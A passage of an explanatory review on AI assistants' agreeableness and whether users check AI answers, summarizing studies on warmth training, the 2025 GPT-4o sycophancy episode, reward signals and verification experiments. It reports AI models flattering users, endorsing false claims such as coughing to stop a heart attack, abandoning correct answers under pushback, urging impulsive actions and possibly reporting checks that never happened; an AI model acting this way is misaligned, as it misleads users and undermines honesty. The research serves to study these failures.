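# How an AI assistant's agreeableness affects whether users check information for themselves

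## What do agreeableness and independent checking mean?

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and give advice in ordinary conversation. They are often agreeable, accepting users' claims, praising their plans and backing down when users object. They also make mistakes, so it matters whether people check an assistant's answers against anything else before acting on them. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether an assistant that agrees with its users leaves them less inclined to check.

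Suppose a user tells an assistant they believe that coughing hard can stop a heart attack. This is a myth, and most assistants will say so, but a friendlier one may not. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's public summary of research by three of its members, describes a warm chatbot that calls coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack and goes along with the idea. To the user, this looks like a second opinion in favour. One user might still look up a heart charity's advice and find the mistake within a minute, while another ends the conversation without checking and remembers the tip.

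### Four kinds of agreeable behaviour

Agreeableness is an assistant's tendency to side with, praise or please its user. It covers at least four behaviours, and the person with the coughing theory could meet any of them. The assistant can agree with the false claim. If a man says he told his father to cough before ringing for an ambulance, it can validate him by saying he did the right thing. It can give way under pushback, first calling the claim a myth and then dropping the correction when the user insists without offering new evidence. Or it can simply be warm, meaning friendly and enthusiastic in tone. Warmth is as compatible with disagreement as with agreement, so an assistant can thank the man for caring about his father while telling him that coughing will not help.

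Sycophancy is a narrower term than agreeableness. It means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the merits do not warrant it. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is a kind tone. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment with whatever the user asserts, and sort it by whether the assistant aligns with a factual statement, a judgement or a feeling. They also separate it from hallucination, which is output with no grounding in reality or in the available data. In their account, a sycophantic reply leans towards pleasing the user, but it may happen to be true. A user deciding whether to check a claim therefore cannot tell from "yes, you're right" alone whether the claim was sound or whether the assistant would have agreed with nearly anything.

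An assistant can validate a user while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. An assistant that replies that they didn't, and that their actions make sense, contradicts the user's stated belief but tells them what they hoped to hear. A test that counted only agreement with explicit claims would score that reply as independent. The paper calls affirming a person's actions, perspective and self-image "social sycophancy", and reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did.

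The two kinds of claim need different checks. A user can settle the question about coughing by looking at a heart charity's website. Whether someone was right to miss a sister's wedding can't be looked up, so the best available test is probably to ask another person, ideally one who knows the sister.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), published in Nature, suggests that tone may not be harmless, even though it looks like the most harmless of the four behaviours. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts intact. They then used the rewritten replies to train GPT-4o and four models that anyone can download. They asked the original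 and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all of which had answers that could be marked right or wrong.

The warm versions were wrong more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Since the original models had erred between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, these are large relative changes, about 60% on average. (The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, well above the average effect.)

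The gap widened when the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's London." The warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap reached 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness, even without a stated belief. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Training can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally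 neutral. Three models trained on these had error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, sometimes produced the same trade-off between warmth and accuracy, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

The training for warmth encouraged empathy, informal wording and inclusive pronouns, but also validating language. It therefore combined at least two of the four behaviours, so the result does not show that a friendly manner alone makes a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in other ways, and that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. The study also examined models' answers, and nobody in it had the chance to check information.

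A study of users has to vary an assistant's warmth and its agreement with them separately. If people who talk to a warm assistant look up fewer facts than people who talk to a cold one, the friendliness might have put them at ease, or the assistant might also have agreed with them more, leaving them with no disagreement to resolve. To distinguish these explanations, some participants need to talk to a warm assistant that contradicts them and others to a cold one that agrees.

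### How training rewards agreement

Developers can build an AI assistant that flatters users without intending to. They first train a model on a large amount of text, and then on examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a later stage, called reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developers score them against a set of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like it.

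How agreeable a model becomes depends a good deal on the relative weight of the reward signals. In a toy case, the total reward is the sum of an accuracy score weighted by *a* and an approval score weighted by *b*. A false but agreeable reply that loses one point on accuracy and gains two on approval earns more total reward than an accurate reply when *b* is more than half of *a*. If this happens over many prompts, the model drifts towards agreement.

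People seem to rate replies more highly when the replies agree with them. In both experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not take their side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the preference data developers collect can favour agreeable replies even when they are no more truthful.

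On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's routine tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model beforehand had liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first public account, *Sycophancy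 in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Ratings are probably not the only source of agreeableness. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate replies rewritten to sound warmer, and the models became less accurate without any further round of ratings. One explanation they offer is that people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so a model that learns kindness from their writing also learns to be evasive.

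Developers now test for sycophancy, and some report progress. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies, which discourage the user too much. But in November 2026, Naveed and Fain reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions. It also scored only 59.6% on factual questions once a user kept pushing back. These results come from different models and different tests, so they do not show which company's assistants are more agreeable.

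### What counts as checking

Independent checking, or verification, means testing a claim against something other than the assistant's word. A user can look in another source, work out the answer themselves, try out what the assistant suggested, or ask another person. For instance, they might run the assistant's code on a small example or redo the sums in a tax calculation. Reading a page that the assistant has linked to also counts as a check, but just noticing the link does not.

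Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count as independent checking either. If an assistant abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones when a user doubts it, a retraction is almost no evidence of whether the original answer was right. Du and colleagues use the term "position collapse" for cases where the assistant concedes because its training favours harmony, even though the user has not argued for anything.

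Whether someone checks an answer depends on motivation, ability and opportunity. They have to want to check, which usually means suspecting that the answer could be wrong and caring if it is. They need enough knowledge to recognise a good source or follow the argument. They also need time, access and something to check against. The man with the coughing theory may not look it up because he feels sure, because he cannot tell a reliable source, such as a heart charity, from an unreliable one, or because his father is on the floor in front of him and he has no time.

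An assistant's agreement most plausibly reduces the user's motivation to check, by removing the doubt that would have prompted it. It may also reduce the opportunity, because a user who never hears of an objection has nothing in particular to look up. Cheng and colleagues compared replies to people describing a personal conflict and found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The analysis was exploratory and covered only the replies, not what users did next.

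An experiment that gives participants a chat window but no search engine cannot show whether they would have searched. Researchers can still ask participants about trust or record their reliance, which means acting on or adopting what the assistant says. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Researchers can also measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. None of these measures can stand in for a measure of checking, because a person can rely on an assistant after checking carefully, or distrust it and still not check.

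Two more terms come from research on older machines, done well before chatbots existed. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at other available information. Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems reliable. In both cases people check too little, but this can happen without the machine agreeing with anyone, such as when an alarm stays silent.

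### Three ways agreement could change checking

The simplest possibility is that people check less often. The user hears that coughing works, feels the matter is settled, and never opens a search engine. A study could detect this by counting searches, opened links or questions to other people, if participants were free to do these things. Agreeableness could also increase checking, since lavish praise might make a wary user suspicious.

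People might instead check in a biased way. If the assistant agrees that coughing saves heart attack victims, a user who would otherwise have searched for whether it works might search for how it works, and stop at the first page that supports the claim. Counting searches would not detect this bias. Researchers would need to examine how the user words his searches, which pages he chooses and when he stops.

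Or people might check as often and as fairly as before, but still side with the assistant. For example, a user reads the charity's page, sees the word "myth", and decides that the page must be out of date or about some other kind of case. This is overreliance despite checking, and researchers can detect it only if they record both the check and the final answer. A reminder to consult another source might help a user who never checked, but it is less likely to help one who has already read the page and dismissed it.

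## How often do people check what an AI assistant tells them?

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% used AI chatbots, most often to look up information (reported in The Next Web, 2026). Estimates of how often such users check the answers range from under a tenth to more than half. Much of that spread arises because studies measured different things, including remarks in chat logs, workers' recollections and clicks on a link.

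### Checks that leave a trace in the chat

Users checked facts or claims that mattered in 8.7% of the 9,830 Claude conversations that Anthropic (2026) studied for its AI Fluency Index. The conversations took place during one week in January 2026, and a Claude model labelled each one for 11 habits that the company regards as good practice. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations and noticed that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%. They asked for changes to a first answer far more often, in 85.7%.

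The 8.7% is a share of conversations, not of doubtful claims, and many conversations contain little to look up, such as those about the wording of a birthday message. Anthropic also kept only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample would not include someone who asks one question about heart attacks, reads the reply and leaves.

A chat log also contains only what passed between the user and Claude. If a user reads Claude's answer in one window and a heart charity's page in another, the log shows no check unless the user mentions it. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that people may run code elsewhere, show a draft to a colleague or compare an answer with what they already know. So the index probably misses a lot of independent checking. It also counts some questioning that isn't independent, such as asking Claude for its rationale.

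Users did less visible checking when Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. They checked facts in 5.5% of these 1,209 conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others. They were also 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. They were still paying attention, though, since they were 14.7 points more likely to explain their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

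One explanation Anthropic offers is that people treat a polished product as finished because it looks finished. Another is that accuracy matters less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. People may also be checking the work outside the conversation, for example by running a program.

Anthropic found that users who refined Claude's answers questioned its reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for users who did not. It therefore encourages people to stay in the conversation. But some of this gap is almost inevitable, because a longer conversation gives users more chances to question something, and questioning an answer is itself a way of refining it.

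Only 30% of conversations included any instruction about how Claude should behave towards the user. Anthropic suggests instructions such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong", which should make an assistant less agreeable. The index does not show whether people who write such instructions also check its answers more often.

Anthropic described the index as a baseline for tracking later changes, but it does not seem to have published a second edition. It has since released a different kind of data from a pilot programme that let three outside research groups study conversations from April and May 2026, with about 250,000 in each study (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. In more than half of the conversations, people handed over work that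 affects others or is hard to undo. People can adapt output without checking it, for example by softening the tone of a legal letter but leaving a wrong deadline in place.

Early results from an Oxford group relate more directly to agreeableness. Users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, and to be more positive where Claude was warm. The results don't show whether users consulted other sources. It is also unclear which came first, because Claude may have disagreed with users who were already arguing with it.

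Outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received the totals without reading the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer even when a conversation contains little relevant evidence. It gives the hypothetical example of a study of users' attitudes to running, in which Claude concludes that someone asking for book recommendations must dislike running. Similarly, a question like "How did the user verify this answer?" could lead Claude to report checks that never happened, unless the question allowed it to reply that there were none.

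### What workers say about their own scrutiny

Surveys can cover what people do after they leave the chat, but they depend on people's memory and honesty. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with AI and reported thinking critically in 555 of them, or 59%.

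Critical thinking includes more than checking, and some participants used the term for writing a careful prompt or making an email sound more like themselves. When participants described what they had done in their own words, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources, a few of which were other AI tools. One participant, a nurse, checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 mentioned checking the sources that the AI itself had cited. These counts include only people who brought up checking, so the true numbers could be higher.

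Participants also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, in the AI's ability to do each task and in their own. Lee and colleagues used a logistic regression, which relates such ratings to the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69. Since *e*^−0.69 is about 0.5, the odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI. A worker with a 60% chance of reporting it would have about a 43% chance with one more point of confidence.

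Self-confidence had the opposite effect. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI raised the odds by about 30%, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output raised them by about 36%. People's belief that the AI could do the particular task mattered, but their general trust in AI tools made no detectable difference once the model included these confidence ratings.

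The reasons people gave for not thinking critically fit the division into motivation, ability and opportunity fairly well. In their answers, 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and 55 considered the task too trivial to need critical thinking. Another 58 described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject well enough, and 44 lacked time. A sales worker with a daily quota said the whole point of using AI was to save time, which left little time to think about the result.

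One lawyer complained that ChatGPT made up information "to agree with whatever points you are trying to make", so he had to spend valuable time verifying it by hand. This is one person's account, but it suggests that an assistant's agreement can prompt users to check its claims once they have learned to distrust that agreement.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation, so the regression does not show that confidence in AI makes people think less. There are at least two other possible explanations. Earlier checking may have led to the confidence. A worker who has checked an AI's translations for months and found them sound will be confident in it, and has some reason to check less. Or the task may explain people's answers about both confidence and thinking. Correcting the grammar of a routine email is easy for an AI and mistakes do little harm, so people may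 feel confident and see no need for scrutiny.

Self-reports are also limited because people may not know how critically they thought. Participants said evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where they rated it, and more effort in 16%. Less effort could mean they evaluated less, or that the AI made evaluation easier. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused an easier task with less critical thinking, often when they were happy with the output. The researchers also first showed everyone examples of critical thinking, which helped people understand the question but may have made them more likely to say yes.

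An assistant that agrees with people might raise their confidence in it, and that confidence might then reduce their scrutiny of its answers. In their survey, Lee and colleagues found a correlation between higher confidence and less scrutiny, but they did not measure how agreeable anyone's assistant was.

### Why surveys disagree

Larger surveys have asked about checking more directly. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports the results for employees. A newer consumer survey comes from the security company F-Secure (2026), and *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release carried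 by National Law Review, gives figures for US users. The last two sources are weaker, but comparing them with the first survey shows how much the answer options affect the results.

| Survey | Check most | In between | Check least |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, employees | 56% most of the time or always | 40% rarely or sometimes | 4% never |
| F-Secure, chatbot users | 29.9% regularly | 34.6% only sometimes | 35.5% rarely or never |
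| National Law Review, US users of AI | 17.4% always | about 70%, the remainder | about 12% rarely or never |

Someone could cite these figures to claim that most people check, that fewer than a third do, or that hardly anyone does. The samples differ too, so wording can't explain the whole gap. Employees using AI for work may well check more than people asking a chatbot about a film.

Even within a single survey, the results depend on how the question is worded. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, while 56% said they usually or always verify its accuracy. Both can be true of the same person, such as someone who checks nine answers in ten. The more informative figure is probably the 42% who said they relied on AI output without evaluating it sometimes or more often, rather than rarely. More than half of the employees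 (56%) also said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

People tend to overstate habits that make them look responsible. The University of Melbourne and KPMG made their survey anonymous for this reason, but still suspect that employees under-reported careless use. F-Secure found that 89.5% of users considered checking to be fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only about a third as many said they checked regularly.

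The Melbourne and KPMG researchers also modelled which employees engaged critically with AI, such as by verifying its output or considering its limitations. Employees who trusted AI systems more tended to engage less critically, which broadly agrees with what Lee and colleagues found for confidence in particular tasks. Those who knew more about AI tended to engage more critically, as did those who had experienced its negative effects. People may learn to check after such experiences, but the researchers surveyed them at only one point in time, so the data can't show which came first.

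### What people open

Browsing records don't rely on people's memory. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the web activity of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI-written summary above the usual results. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

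Users could have checked, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. But comparing pages with and without a summary isn't a fair test of what summaries do, because the searches differed. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word and only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of their bank has to click to reach its website, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce only wants a number, so some of the gap would exist even if Google had never introduced summaries.

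Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. People follow links out of curiosity, and they can compare a summary with the snippets below it without clicking. Pew Research Center also put users who went straight from Google to another site in a separate category, although typing in a heart charity's address would be a good way to check. The researchers did not see users' screens, so they reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, and a few results will have changed in between.

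In a press release in the National Law Review, 46% of AI users said they manually check the sources that AI tools provide. That figure and the 1% could both be accurate, because the 46% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of visits. If 46 people in 100 opened a source once in every 50 summaries, and the others never did, the click rate would be just under 1% and nearly all the summaries would go unchecked.

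*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), a small laboratory study, gave 22 participants a screen with a web search engine on one side and a chatbot on the other. Each person thought aloud while answering four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. The published percentages imply that participants used the chatbot in 62 of the 88 sessions and also used web search in 45 of those 62. That is a much higher rate of consulting a second source than the logs or clicks suggest. However, the participants knew that someone was watching, and the search box was right beside the chat. Some may also have used the two tools for different purposes, without comparing the answers.

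Using both tools did not reliably help. Participants combined them most often on the traction question, in 16 of 22 sessions, and the share of correct answers fell from 59% before searching to 14% afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. On two easier questions, nearly everyone ended up correct. The error rates are out of date because the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The more lasting finding is that people can consult a second source and end up wrong but more confident.

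Browsing records and observed sessions come closest to measuring independent checking because they show whether a person opened something other than the AI's answer. Surveys can capture offline checks, such as asking a colleague, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. None of these studies isolates agreeableness. Pew's users read summaries that were not part of a conversation, and Mayerhofer and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot. Yazan and colleagues addressed that problem in a browser-tracking experiment.

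## Does an agreeable assistant make people check less?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the closest to a direct test. It gave 199 people either a warm or a neutral chatbot and recorded which web pages each person opened while answering factual questions. People with the warm chatbot accepted more of its wrong answers. It is unclear whether they also checked less, because the results are compatible with anything from a steep fall in checking to a rise.

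### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, showed its answer on the same page from the start, and participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. Three of its answers were right and three were wrong, and the researchers randomized which questions had the wrong ones.

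The wrong answers were believable. On the question about forests, the chatbot sometimes named French Guiana. French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, the correct answer at the time, but it is a territory, not a country. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer they found in search results as the chatbot's mistake, so a participant who ran a quick search could find the same mistake again.

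The researchers had the chatbot rewrite its neutral answers in a warm style, so that only the style differed. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot at 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one at 4.78. Both ratings are above the midpoint, so the study compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one.

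Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited, but not what they read there. The researchers counted other chatbots and AI-written search summaries as AI pages, and everything else as non-AI pages.

For each outcome, they fitted a logistic regression that allowed for differences between people and between questions. The table gives each coefficient as an odds ratio, the factor by which warmth multiplied the odds of that outcome. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that warmth made no difference. The 95% intervals are based on 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient.

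| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth (standard error) | *p* | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a non-AI page | −0.59 (0.88) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.1 |
| Opened an AI page | 0.24 (0.77) | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.8 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 (0.84) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.5 |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 (0.33) | 0.03 | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.9 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 (0.35) | 0.06 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.8 |

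### Did warmth change how often people checked?

If someone would open a non-AI page for half of the questions with the neutral chatbot, an odds ratio of 0.55 would lower that to 36% with the warm one. At the ends of the interval, the figure would be 9% or 76%. The study found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out that warmth nearly stops such a person from checking, or that it makes them check a good deal more.

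The group average would change less, because many people checked every time or never, and a change in the odds barely affects how often they check. Participants opened non-AI pages for about 55% of the questions. If that was the rate with the neutral chatbot, a standard approximation for this kind of regression puts the rate with the warm one between 38% and 63%. A fall to 38% would still be large.

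If the true odds ratio is 0.55, researchers using this design would need roughly 3,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer participants if each person used the warm chatbot for some questions and the neutral one for others, because this would remove much of the noise from differences between people.

The analysis may also have hidden part of an effect. Yazan and colleagues adjusted for how much each participant trusted chatbots, but participants rated their trust after the task. If a warm tone leads people to trust chatbots more, and they check less as a result, adjusting for trust would remove that effect from the results.

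The researchers also excluded 32 of the 231 participants. One of their rules removed anyone who finished in under five minutes and chose the chatbot's answer all six times. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who aren't trying, but it may also exclude the people least inclined to check. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was tracking them.

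### Why did people accept more wrong answers?

The result for wrong answers is clearer. A participant with a 40% chance of choosing the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 58% chance of choosing the warm one's. A drop in checking doesn't seem to explain this overreliance, because the regression adjusted for the number of pages each person opened. People may instead have weighed the evidence differently. Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflicted, warmth nudged participants towards the chatbot's side without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them thought the tone was a reason to trust it less.

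There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. Warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, so it may just make people agree more in general. Yazan and colleagues report nine regressions that include warmth, and only the one behind this finding has a *p*-value below 0.05. People with the warm chatbot were also not clearly less accurate when it was wrong (*p* = 0.35). Agreement can rise without accuracy falling because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

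### Who checked, and when?

Differences between participants were far larger than any effect of tone. Eighty-two participants opened a non-AI page for every question, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 never did. Yet 115 said afterwards that they checked in certain circumstances. People may believe they are more selective than they are, although some may have been selective about opening AI pages instead.

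Participants were no more likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right (coefficient 0.02, *p* = 0.92), but they checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Few participants followed the chatbot's links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited.

Opening more non-AI pages did not predict more correct answers either, perhaps because the researchers had taken the chatbot's mistakes from search results. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. People who seek out a second AI may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than the AI's help.

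Trust had the strongest link with checking. When trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher (1.15 points on a seven-point scale), the odds of opening a non-AI page were about one-fifteenth as high. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that participants had before the study, and conclude that it drives the decision to check. But participants rated their trust at the end, so checking could also have affected trust. Someone who looked up all six answers had a good chance of finding a chatbot mistake, which would have given them reason to report lower trust.

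The study provides little evidence about agreement, because the chatbot answered before participants had expressed a view it could agree with. A friendly tone and praise for a question might put someone at ease, but neither confirms their own belief. Yazan and colleagues' participants received an answer, cheerful or not, but unlike the man who thinks that coughing stops a heart attack, they did not hear an assistant back an idea of their own.

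### What do people look for when a chatbot shares their view?

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) directly varied whether a chatbot agreed with its users. They asked Americans for their position on one of three policies: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief. Each person then used a GPT-4 chatbot to research the policy for a short essay. The chatbot either supported the person's view, stayed neutral or opposed it. The researchers created these versions by changing the chatbot's instructions and the documents it drew on.

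People sent about the same number of queries with each chatbot, averaging 3.65 with the agreeing one, 3.53 with the neutral one and 3.88 with the opposing one (*p* = 0.15). This is weak evidence that agreement doesn't reduce searching, because the researchers required at least three queries from everyone, and the chatbot's stance could affect only the few beyond that. They also told participants not to use other tools, so the study couldn't test whether agreement makes people less likely to check other websites.

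People's queries did lean more towards their existing views when the chatbot agreed with them. Two researchers, who did not know which chatbot each participant had used, coded a sample of the queries as fitting the participant's view, going against it or neutral. They agreed closely, and one of them coded the rest. Each participant's score was the percentage of queries that fitted their view minus the percentage that went against it. For example, a supporter of sanctuary cities who sent two queries about the benefits of funding them and two neutral ones would score 50%. The average score was 42.9% with the agreeing chatbot, 15.6% with the neutral one and 12.3% with the opposing one.

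This difference is large, about one standard deviation. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is slightly weaker evidence because its users came from an earlier experiment by the same team. But the researchers randomly assigned people to the agreeing and opposing versions, and the gap between those two groups is the largest.

One participant replied to the chatbot, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." This may show how the bias arises, with the chatbot mentioning arguments on the user's side and the user asking for more. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people copy the style of whoever they are talking to and express their opinions more freely to someone who shares them.

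Some of the bias comes from the chat format itself. In the earlier experiment, with 115 people, Sharma and colleagues compared a conventional search engine with two neutral chatbots, one of which cited its sources. The average score was 1.5% with the search engine, compared with 15.0% and 16.2% with the chatbots, and citing sources made no difference.

Participants sent these queries to the assistant whose stance was in question, so the queries were not independent checks. The study shows that people ask an agreeing chatbot for more of the same kind of answer. Another experiment would have to test whether they do this when they use a search engine or talk to a friend.

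After the search, participants read two new articles on the policy, one for each side, and rated how far they agreed with each on a five-point scale. The gap between the two ratings was 2.44 points among people who had used the agreeing chatbot, 1.84 among those who had used the neutral one, and 1.51 among those who had used the opposing one. The gap in how much they trusted the two articles followed a broadly similar pattern, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.06). The whole study took about 20 minutes, so even a short session with an agreeable assistant can make a contrary source less persuasive. Participants did not find the agreeing chatbot significantly more biased than the neutral one, although they did notice the opposing chatbot's bias.

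### Flattery, conversation and challenge

Other experiments have varied something close to agreement or measured something close to checking. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State University, describes a study of 477 people in which Liao and Sundar recorded clicks on a verification button. Participants asked a health chatbot a question, and it gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in a more or less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

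Nearly half of those who could check the answer with a single click did so, but McVerry does not give separate figures for the more and less conversational versions. A difference between them would be direct evidence that style changes checking, but not that agreement does, since a chatty reply need not take the user's side.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) distinguishes the effects of flattery from those of slanted information. Participants used an AI search tool to look up ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing just one. The tool's results favoured or opposed the policy, and its tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the results strongly affected attitudes to the policy, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew of ranked-choice voting.

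The flattery may have worked by making participants like the tool more, think less hard about what it told them, or feel less need to hear the other side. Their attitudes alone don't show which of these happened. The tool's slant for or against the policy also didn't depend on the participant's own view, so the study tested flattery more than agreement.

In the experiment, people who already trusted AI were less swayed by slanted results, whereas Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots were more likely to accept the chatbots' wrong answers. The two studies measured different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other outright, but they show why a rise in trust is poor evidence that people are checking less.

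Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the effects of warmth and agreement by varying independently whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral and whether it adapted its stance to the user's. When the chatbot adapted its stance, users trusted it more if it was neutral and less if it was complimentary. If people check less when they trust an assistant more, agreement alone might reduce checking, while agreement with compliments might increase it. This is only a prediction, because the study measured trust and not checking.

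Hall and Hart published an experiment on chatbot validation in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts more fully and felt that they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

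Hall and Hart interpret the longer, fuller replies as a sign of cognitive engagement, the effort people put into reasoning about a problem. Working through an objection can be a form of independent checking, but people may also write at length just to defend their view. For example, someone whose chatbot asks whether they have considered their partner's side has more to answer than someone who hears that their feelings make sense, and may use the whole reply to explain why the partner is wrong. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to look at whether people raised objections to their own view or changed their minds for a good reason.

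People can feel they have learned something without checking anything. The experiment suggests that people think less when a chatbot validates them than when it challenges them. This could make them less likely to check, but the experiment does not show that it does. Researchers could have asked participants a week later whether they had talked the problem over with their partner or a friend.

### Agreement does not always mislead people

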